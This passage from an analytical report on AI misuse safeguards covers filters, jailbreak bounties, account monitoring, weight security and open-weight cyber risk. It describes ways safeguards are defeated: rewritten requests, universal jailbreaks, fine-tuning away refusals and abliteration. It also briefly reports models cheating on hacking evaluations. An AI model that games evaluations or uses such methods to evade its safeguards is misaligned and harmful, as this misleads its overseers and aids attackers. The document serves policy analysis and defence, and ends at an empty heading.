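The team trained its probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a hard test because the intruder and the hospital's contractor may ask exactly the same question. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team instructed to act as a filter, with the probe that the team selected for further experiments.

| Error measured by Kramár and colleagues | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
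|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plainly worded attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack conversations missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests rewritten to avoid detection, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe raised about half as many false alarms as the language model on harmless security questions but missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks, so neither filter is clearly better. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error rate by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending about 8 percent of requests to the language model, although the margins of error were wide. They suspect that wrong labels in the test data explain some of the mistakes, and they say their methods do little against attackers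 who adapt to the filter. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini, but these figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

The probe's results also depend on how the team weighed different errors when setting the threshold. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare and most customers never ask about security, but it puts most of the inconvenience on security professionals.

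### The model's refusal

If the filter lets the man's request through, the model may still decline it. During training, developers give the model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, and reward it for responding to new ones in the same way. The model bases its response on the whole conversation and can give partial help. It might explain how hospitals usually protect their records but decline to examine this hospital's network. Refusal training needs no separate program, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer.

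But training only makes the model more likely to refuse. Kramár and colleagues turned to filters because they judged that current refusal training was not enough. A trained model also sometimes refuses honest users, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a drug would be fatal so that she can avoid it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. NIST warns that this can make the model refuse less often, and advises developers to consider when to allow it.

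### The answer

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model mid-sentence. Unlike an input classifier, it can detect whether the model has produced anything dangerous. If the answer contains only general advice about passwords, there is little reason to block it. But the classifier can miss a harmful passage if it checks the answer without the question that prompted it.

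*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that Anthropic tested, an exchange classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. The company offered bounties to people who could get detailed answers past its filters to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the older pair of filters and two in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. Four attacks on the older filters worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

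The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computing than the older filters. Anthropic reduced the computing needed by putting a probe in front of the classifier, much as Google did. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. The final version's filters use 3.5 percent as much computing as the older pair.

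To measure the effect on honest users, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that the first version of these filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. If the older pair in the 2026 tests added about as much computing, the final system adds less than 1 percent.

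The new design uses much less computing, but it probably improves things for honest users less than it seems to. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older filters and set their own thresholds, those filters refused only 0.073 percent of queries. Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent may therefore come from different settings and ways of counting rather than from the new design.

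Evidence on the final system's resistance to attack is encouraging but limited. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. But with only one discovery, the true rate of serious weaknesses could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the older filters' measured rate of 0.019. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

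Anthropic also tested its filters on roughly 7,000 recorded attacks. The best probe, used alone, missed about 1.4 percent of them. That is much better than Google's results, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic has the better probe, because questions about nerve agents are easier to separate from everyday traffic than questions about software flaws, and the recorded attackers could not adapt when the new filter blocked them. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its separate classifiers did, so it would interfere more with the work of chemists and biologists.

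### Why most alarms are false

A filter can catch nearly all attacks and still be wrong about almost every request it flags. For example, a company might receive 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. If its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, it will flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Less than 1 percent of the flagged requests would then be malicious.

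More generally, if *m* is the share of requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the proportion of flags that are right is

*mc* / (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

Catching the last five attacks would barely change the result, because the filter would still raise 10,000 wrong flags alongside 100 correct ones. For half the flags to be right, the filter could flag only about one harmless request in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

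Filters with published measurements have this problem too. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, Anthropic's filters would refuse 5,000 of the 10 million requests. Even if they caught all 100 attacks, only 2 percent of the refused requests would be attacks. Google's probe, which flags 0.7 percent of harmless requests, would flag about 70,000 of them.

Developers can miss this if they look only at test scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that test sets contain a far larger share of misuse than real traffic does. Without any change to the filter in the example, 99.9 percent of its flags would be right if half the requests in a test were malicious.

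The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on what the company does with them. If it leaves a customer's question unanswered, the customer may just be annoyed. If staff spent three minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 500 hours. If the company closed every flagged account, it would punish about a hundred honest people for each attacker.

This is why companies combine layers, but the results depend on how they combine them. Suppose the company sends every flagged request to a second filter that recognises 95 percent of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless requests. About 90 attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half the flagged requests are now attacks, but the company misses ten attacks instead of five. If it instead ran two filters like the first one side by side and blocked a request when either flagged it, it would on average miss fewer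 than one of the 100 attacks but flag almost 20,000 harmless requests.

Both calculations assume that the filters' mistakes are unrelated. If two filters miss the same attacks, running both stops no more attacks than running one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings of attacks by their probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than the rankings by two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked best. Because the layers' mistakes can overlap, a company can't multiply their error rates to find out how safe the whole system is, and has to test the layers together.

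### The account

A company can reduce false alarms much further by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Suppose ten accounts send the 100 malicious requests, and about a million accounts send the harmless ones, with ten requests from each account. If the company reviews an account only after three flags, it would almost certainly review all ten malicious accounts and probably none of the honest ones, because an honest customer would very rarely set off three false alarms by chance.

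This search also lets the company notice patterns that a filter on a single request can't detect. If the man first asks how hospitals store records, then which software one hospital uses, and then how to exploit a flaw in it, the sequence is more suspicious than any one of the questions alone. NIST recommends checking traffic in stages, starting with inexpensive automated scans and having human reviewers examine what those scans find. It also advises companies to test their detection systems regularly, including by red-teaming.

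The calculation is too optimistic for specialists such as security engineers, whose false alarms are not random because their everyday work resembles an attack. If a filter flags 6.7 percent of harmless security questions, as Google's probe did, about one engineer in 40 would get three flags within ten questions, and nearly all would within a hundred. A company can raise the limit for busy accounts, but that would also allow attackers more flags.

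Account monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The company must keep conversations long enough to compare them, and some of its staff may read them, which matters to a doctor describing a patient or a journalist protecting a source. NIST asks developers to preserve users' privacy while they monitor but leaves them to work out how. The company also can't connect requests unless it can trace them to the same person. The reseller who sold access to our intruder may have hundreds of customers behind one account, so the company sees all their activity mixed together.

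### The response

Once the company has good evidence against the man, it can limit his account or close it. In an extreme case, it can return all customers to an earlier version of the model or withdraw the model, and NIST lists both as options. Closing an account is quick and easy, but it may come too late. The agent that broke into the Argentine healthcare organisation needed less than 90 minutes, so a team that reviewed flags the next morning could only investigate what had happened. A ban also does little to stop the man if he can buy access from another reseller.

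NIST advises companies to decide in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse, to plan for new kinds of misuse and to consider practising for urgent cases. It also advises them to address public concerns promptly. A fair appeals process would be one way to do this, and honest customers will probably need one, given the false-alarm figures.

The company may also report the man to the police, warn the hospital or tell other developers what he tried. NIST recommends that companies share verified reports in a common format with incident databases and with one another. Verification matters because a company that passed on every flag would mostly accuse innocent people. But checking takes time, and a warning helps the hospital most if it arrives before the attack has finished.

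Finally, the company can fix the weakness, for example by adding the successful attack to its classifier's training data. NIST suggests that companies pay outsiders who report weaknesses, so that they can learn about them before criminals use them. It also suggests promising not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Without such a promise, a researcher who tests the filters may lose her account, because her tests look like attacks to the company's monitoring system.

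### Vetted access

Some people need the abilities that these layers block. A virologist developing a vaccine may ask what makes a virus spread more easily, and penetration testers break into systems at the owners' request. Google's probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. A developer could raise the threshold for flagging to help these users, but the higher threshold would apply to everyone, including attackers.

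Under vetted access, the developer relaxes safeguards only for selected customers. A virologist might prove where she works, explain her research and agree to let the company keep records of her use. The company could then relax its biology filters on her account while leaving its cyberattack filters in place. NIST also recommends a related arrangement in which vetted outside researchers who study safeguards may get a model with fewer protections so that they can look for flaws.

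The same method can give defenders a head start. NIST suggests that a developer could first release a model to a limited group, such as cybersecurity professionals who use it to fix software flaws, and then gradually widen access. This works only if the defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a model of similar ability. Downloadable models have trailed hosted ones by only four to eight months, and many hospitals take longer than that to update their systems, so the head start may be too short for the organizations that need it most.

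Vetting can establish that someone works at a laboratory, but not that they are honest, and vetted accounts are attractive to thieves because the usual filters don't apply to them. Vetting also favours people with well-known employers. An independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have equally good reasons for wanting access but find them much harder to prove. The developer decides who may do certain kinds of research with its model, and it has an incentive to approve its largest customers.

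### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. Under know-your-customer rules, a bank must verify who its customers are, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and watch for unusual transactions. Microsoft (2023) made a voluntary commitment to support extending this idea to AI services, and discussed it in more detail three years later.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls on governments to expand such checks at several points in the AI supply chain. Providers would check customers who obtain either "frontier-scale compute", meaning enough computing power to work with the most advanced models, or "elevated access to high-risk capabilities". They would have to identify the customer, find out who ultimately controls the access, and watch for signs of account theft, evasion of the checks or serious misuse.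 Ferreira (2026), in *Microsoft says AI is 'veering off course' and 'will not save itself'*, described the proposal as banking-style checks for cloud computing, but the checks on customers with elevated access may matter more for hosted models. These checks would legally require the vetting that developers now do by choice.

Microsoft also wants governments to agree on a common baseline, so that criminals cannot go to the country with the weakest checks. The baseline would cover when a provider must investigate a customer more closely, how it should verify owners, what records it should keep and how providers could share information safely. The proposal accompanies a call for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models.

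Asking who ultimately controls an account is the most useful part of these checks against illegal resellers. If a company that claims to run a translation service is selling its access to strangers, a check on its owners and activity might reveal this where a valid payment card would not. The man who wants to break into the hospital might never face such a check, because he has an ordinary account and the rules would cover him only if the developer limited hacking abilities to users with elevated access. If he ran a small open-weight model on a rented server, he would need far less than frontier-scale computing power.

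Banks' experience is a reason for modest expectations, since criminals still open accounts through front companies and with other people's identities. The checks would also take a larger share of income from small providers than from Microsoft, which sells both cloud computing and access to AI models. But a legal duty to run them would protect careful providers from losing customers to careless ones, which voluntary checks cannot do.

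### When safeguards are good enough

If a developer cannot reduce the risk enough, NIST advises it to consider changing or delaying the release. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a model is released. Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a company holding back models because of its filters. Its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted his announcement that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

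The pause, also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), is easy to confuse with another decision in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and that Amodei said no particular incident had led to this. The pause on general release lasts until the filters improve, and the word "general" may leave room for release to selected customers.

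The pause is better evidence of restraint than another promise would be, because it postponed product launches. But Amodei's announcement gives no figure for the standard the filters had to meet. The filters may have missed too many attacks, or caught enough only by blocking too many honest users. When releases resume, outsiders who don't know which problem it was will find it hard to tell whether the filters have improved.

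A legislature that wanted to require "appropriate safeguards" would have to be more specific, and the obvious numerical thresholds all have problems. If it required filters to catch 90 percent of attacks, Google's probe would pass on plainly worded requests, where it caught 91 percent, but fail on rewritten ones, where it caught 58 percent. A company could also pass by blocking almost everything, so the rule would need a limit on false alarms. The legislature would then have to decide whether that limit covered only requests from ordinary customers or also those from security engineers and virologists.

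Requiring that most of a monitor's flags be correct would make little sense, because the share that are correct depends on how many attackers use the service. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* suggests a more workable starting point. It fixes the share of harmless traffic that a monitor may flag, then compares how much misuse different monitors catch within that limit. A developer can measure how often its monitor flags its own harmless traffic without knowing how common misuse is. But people would still disagree about the limit, and they should probably accept more false alarms to prevent a biological weapon than to prevent a fraudulent email.

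Rules for individual filters would also not account for how the layers work together. A company with a mediocre input filter and excellent account monitoring may stop more attacks than one with the reverse, and test results may be out of date within months if attackers adapt. NIST avoids the problem by asking for safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk" and for records of the evidence behind each release decision. A regulator could easily check whether those records exist, but to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate, it would need people who could judge the evidence and enough access to the model to test the layers together.

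## Stolen weights and downloadable models

Most of the layers that obstruct the man who wants a hospital's patient records run on the developer's machines. If he gets his own copy of the weights, he can run the model on a rented server with no filters and no account to close. He no longer needs a reseller, and the developer never sees his requests.

Anyone who has a model's weights faces only the safeguards trained into the model, and can change the model. Brief further training on examples of compliance can undo much of its tendency to refuse. Abliteration, the editing technique that the Paris Declaration mentions, takes even less work. Often neither is needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a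 hacking task, so the testers asked again. The nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from the other model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Who might steal a model

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model and pays only to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the cost of running a leading model of the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

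RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within days. In 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases the leakers already had a copy, so they didn't need to break into the developer's network.

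Contractors' access creates a similar risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. This happened the same day Anthropic launched the model to a limited set of users. Gaining access to a model is less serious than copying it, because the developer can still cut off the intruders.

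Criminals might steal weights to use or sell them. An intelligence service would have more ways to steal them, including bribing or threatening staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and using software flaws that nobody else knows about. It would also have good reason to keep the theft secret and not share the model. Theft by a state might therefore give a foreign government's hackers a model without safeguards but do little, at least at first, to help someone attacking a hospital.

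### Keeping the weights in

Weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Few of the many employees who need to run the model also need to read the whole file, so a company can give most of them an interface that returns answers without letting them copy the weights.

RAND first recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It also recommends an insider-threat programme for those who still have access, which can include background screening, alerts for unusual behaviour and a rule that no one can move the weights alone. To harden the machines, a company removes unneeded software and brings in skilled outsiders to attack them. It can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware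 keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip.

A company can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy that in about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each server could send out only 40 kilobytes per second, enough for roughly 10,000 tokens of text, copying the model from one server would take more than two years. But a thief who controlled a thousand such servers could split the file among them and finish in under a day, so the company also has to monitor the total leaving all its servers.

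These defences slow down legitimate work. Researchers want to inspect and alter the weights, and customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the company cannot disconnect it. The strictest measures also take years to build into data centres.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and asked which attackers could carry out which attacks. The report covers 38 ways to steal the weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

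| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
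| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 5 is still mostly an aspiration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres, claims only that a Level 5 system "could plausibly thwart" these operations.

The leading American developers appear to be around level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for leading AI companies in general. This evidence is thin because it rests on anonymous accounts and outsiders' judgement. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, also had to estimate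 the companies' levels because none had stated one publicly.

The companies' own claims are harder to place on the scale. Anthropic said the security standard it adopted in 2025 protects against most attackers, but excluded the most capable, such as state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Google DeepMind's safety policy recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but recommending a level does not mean the company has reached it.

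By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that their case for safety therefore depends on extremists neither getting past the filters nor obtaining the weights. A company securely at level 3 could reasonably claim that extremists won't obtain its weights, but one just below that level might lose them to a criminal gang willing to sell them.

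Probably no company could reach level 5 alone, because it would have to defeat a foreign intelligence service using only a private budget and without police powers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Even if a model's weights are perfectly protected, others can still copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them. US agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were doing this systematically to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Monitoring accounts helps against distillation, which locked servers do not prevent. RAND's *Securing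 AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind a model, and an employee could give away some of those methods in a brief conversation.

### Before the weights go out

A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft, but it has to finish its work on preventing misuse before release. Refusal training isn't worth much effort because users can reverse it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data should last longer.

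The best evidence that filtering training data can protect models from tampering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They then trained the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects.

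The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. A larger model might learn the missing material from fewer examples, or work some of it out from the biology it had learned.

The developer can also test the worst version of its model that an attacker could make. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. The altered model still scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be under its threshold for high risk, and the company released the weights. This kind of test is much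 more informative than counting refusals, but it can only include the methods and data available at the time, and attackers can keep improving a published model for years.

If the results are bad, the developer can delay releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company held back the weights to finish its safety work. A delay gives defenders time to use the model first and outsiders time to test it.

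In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reported that the model, given initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated network, completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Government testers can warn about a model before its release, but the developer decides whether to release it unless a law gives someone else a veto.

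### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released through its apps and API on 23 October. The company removed hacking-related material from both the training data and the practice tasks on which it rewards the model, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. It aimed to make the model less skilled at finding and exploiting flaws while preserving its general coding ability, and said it did not want its weights to extend what open models could do in cyberattacks.

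*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The filtered version of the model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3 percent for the original K3. K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without it, the upgrade from K3 would have raised the share of tasks completed by about 57 percentage points, and the filtering removed fewer than ten of those. Someone choosing a free model for an attack in November still got one far better than Moonshot's previous release.

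How the company built the model may partly explain this. Maier (2026) concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could only remove material from the later training stages, and anything the base had already learned about hacking would have stayed. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the researchers filtered the data from the start.

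Hacking is also harder to filter out of training data than biology. A recipe for growing a virus consists partly of specialised facts that a developer can find and delete. But a model exploits a software flaw in much the same way as it repairs a program. It reads code, finds the error, runs tools and tries again when something fails. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A company that develops a model this good at programming will probably make it good at hacking too.

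An independent test soon supported this. On 8 December, Britain's AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared Kimi with a model that Anthropic had released in June under tight restrictions. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Each success with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi did not refuse any requests, so the testers did not need to modify it.

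Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. The networks had no staff defending them, and both models failed on the hardest one. Even so, the filtered model performed about as well as a model whose developer considered it too dangerous for general release. Without a test of the unfiltered version on the same networks, nobody can say how much the filtering reduced the model's skill. Moonshot's test measured the model as released, so it does not show how much further training someone would need to restore the missing skill.

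Moonshot aims not to extend the limits of open models, a form of marginal-risk reasoning that uses rivals' latest releases as the baseline. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so a model that scored 81 percent gave attackers nothing they could not already download.

### Why publish weights at all

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot easily match. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines, keeping patient data in the building, and adapt it to its own records. No company can retire the model or change it without warning. AISI, which has done much of the testing of these models for dangerous abilities, also relies on open weights for some of its safety research, because studying how a model works internally requires access to its weights.

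Downloadable models can also be much cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with either of two Claude models. It estimated that the same amount of text would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers, but they also help small charities that want to check their websites for flaws.

Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because they let more organisations examine their own software. This is plausible, particularly for people whom vetted access tends to exclude. Defenders can use the model without asking an American company for permission, and no filter will misclassify their work as an attack.

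The argument is weaker where defenders are slow. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found these flaws and published the fixes, but an attacker could still exploit the flaws before the fixes reached users. Software makers can shorten that delay, but an organisation that takes months to install updates gains little from a free model that finds more flaws.

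Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited the question after a wave of critical flaws came to light in October. He noted that incident responders were strained, but took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and resources were going into repairs. The NCSC reported rising attacks a month later, which makes his reading look somewhat optimistic but does not establish that open-weight models have done more harm than good.

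### How long a head start lasts

The value of safeguards on hosted models depends partly on how soon a downloadable model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first publicly available closed model to reach the score of the best open-weight model on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

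The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on an index of hacking-related tests in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

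These figures come from different tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Epoch AI's comparison. AISI's December result matched Kimi to a model from June, which suggests a lag of about five months in cybersecurity. That fits its July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap in general ability has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

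All of these estimates start from a closed model's public release, but companies may have had the same ability internally before then. Benchmarks can also overstate how capable open-weight models are. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

The lag between hosted and downloadable models limits what a rule can achieve if it binds only the developers of hosted models. Suppose such a rule works perfectly, so nobody can misuse a new hacking ability that appears in a hosted model in January. Going by Epoch AI's figure, an attacker can download a model with similar ability by July or August from a developer the rule does not cover. After that, the rule stops only people who cannot run or rent the downloadable model.

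Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, but this underrates the delay before open-weight models catch up. Six months is enough to repair a great deal of software if defenders get the stronger model at the start, and AISI describes the gap as time to prepare in this way. The delay helps much less against fraud or fabricated sexual images, where there is no flaw to repair and older downloadable models are already good enough.

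A badly designed rule could even shorten the head start. If it made a company withhold a hosted model from everyone, including defenders, for three months while work on open-weight models continued, a six-month lead would shrink to three. Giving vetted defenders early access would avoid this. The lead would also shrink less if open-weight developers depend on distilling hosted models, because the delay would hold them up too. How much they depend on it is uncertain, so nobody can yet say with confidence how many months of protection a rule on hosted models would provide.

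## Red-teaming and security assessment

Tests measure the share of attacks a filter misses, the effect of removing hacking material from training data and how far open-weight models lag. Developers rely on such tests to decide whether a model is ready for release, and outsiders have little other evidence. Red-teaming is the best-known kind of test, but a security assessment also has to establish what the model could do without its safeguards and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

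### From a threat to a decision

Testers first decide which attacker and which harm to assess. "Could someone misuse this model for hacking?" is too vague to test, because the answer is always yes. A developer worried about the theft of a hospital's patient records might instead ask whether someone with no hacking experience, $500 and a month to spare could steal them with the model's help. These details determine how hard the testers should try. A safeguard that withstands an hour of attempts stops someone who gives up by then, but may not stop a criminal gang that keeps trying.

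The testers then measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, because a refusal might hide a dangerous ability that a better-worded request would bring out. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails.

AISI measures models' abilities in several ways. The simplest is a set of written questions. Longer tasks may require a complete laboratory protocol, which graders mark out of ten. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Hacking tests have an agent work through a simulated network. Studies with human participants, like the one on viral recovery, come closest to showing how much a model would help a real attacker.

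A low score can mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. In 2026 AISI found that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing testers allow it. Cheating can also make scores too high, and AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

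Next, the red team switches the safeguards on and tries to get the same help from the product that customers will use. It has to check the quality of the answers, because a model that no longer refuses may still give vague or wrong ones. The developer then combines the results of both tests. Suppose the unguarded model raises a novice's chance of success from 2 to 10 percent, and one novice in ten gets past the safeguards. On average, the guarded model adds 0.8 percentage points instead of 8. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people will try and how much damage a success would do, and red-teaming can't measure either.

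Executives decide whether to release the model, restrict it or delay it. If they order repairs, the testers need to retest with variations of the attack that worked, because a filter trained on one attack may recognise only that one. They should also check how many more legitimate requests the repaired filter blocks. Finally, the company publishes what it can without giving attackers instructions.

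The voluntary commitments cover these steps unevenly.

| Step | What the commitments ask for | What they leave to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the attacker and the harm | Attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks (White House, 2023) | The attacker's skill, time and money; whether to include fraud or sexual imagery |
| Measure ability without safeguards | Tests of whether a model lowers barriers to weapons or hacking (White House, 2023) | Whether to switch the safeguards off, and how hard to try |
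| Test the safeguards | Internal and external red-teaming (White House, 2023) | How long it lasts and what counts as a failure |
| Judge the remaining risk | Thresholds set in advance (Seoul) | Where the thresholds lie |
| Decide on release | No release if the risk stays above the threshold (Seoul) | The judgement that it is below |
| Fix | Repair of the problems found (Hiroshima code, 2026 accord) | Which problems are serious enough, and the deadline |
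| Test again | Monitoring after release (Hiroshima code) | Whether anyone repeats the attack that worked |
| Publish | A report on significant new models (White House, 2023) | Which dangerous results to withhold |

A company could therefore find a flaw, patch it and report the patch without anyone checking that it works. It could also leave fraud out of its testing, even though AISI published a way in 2026 to measure how much models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

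### What the UK institute found

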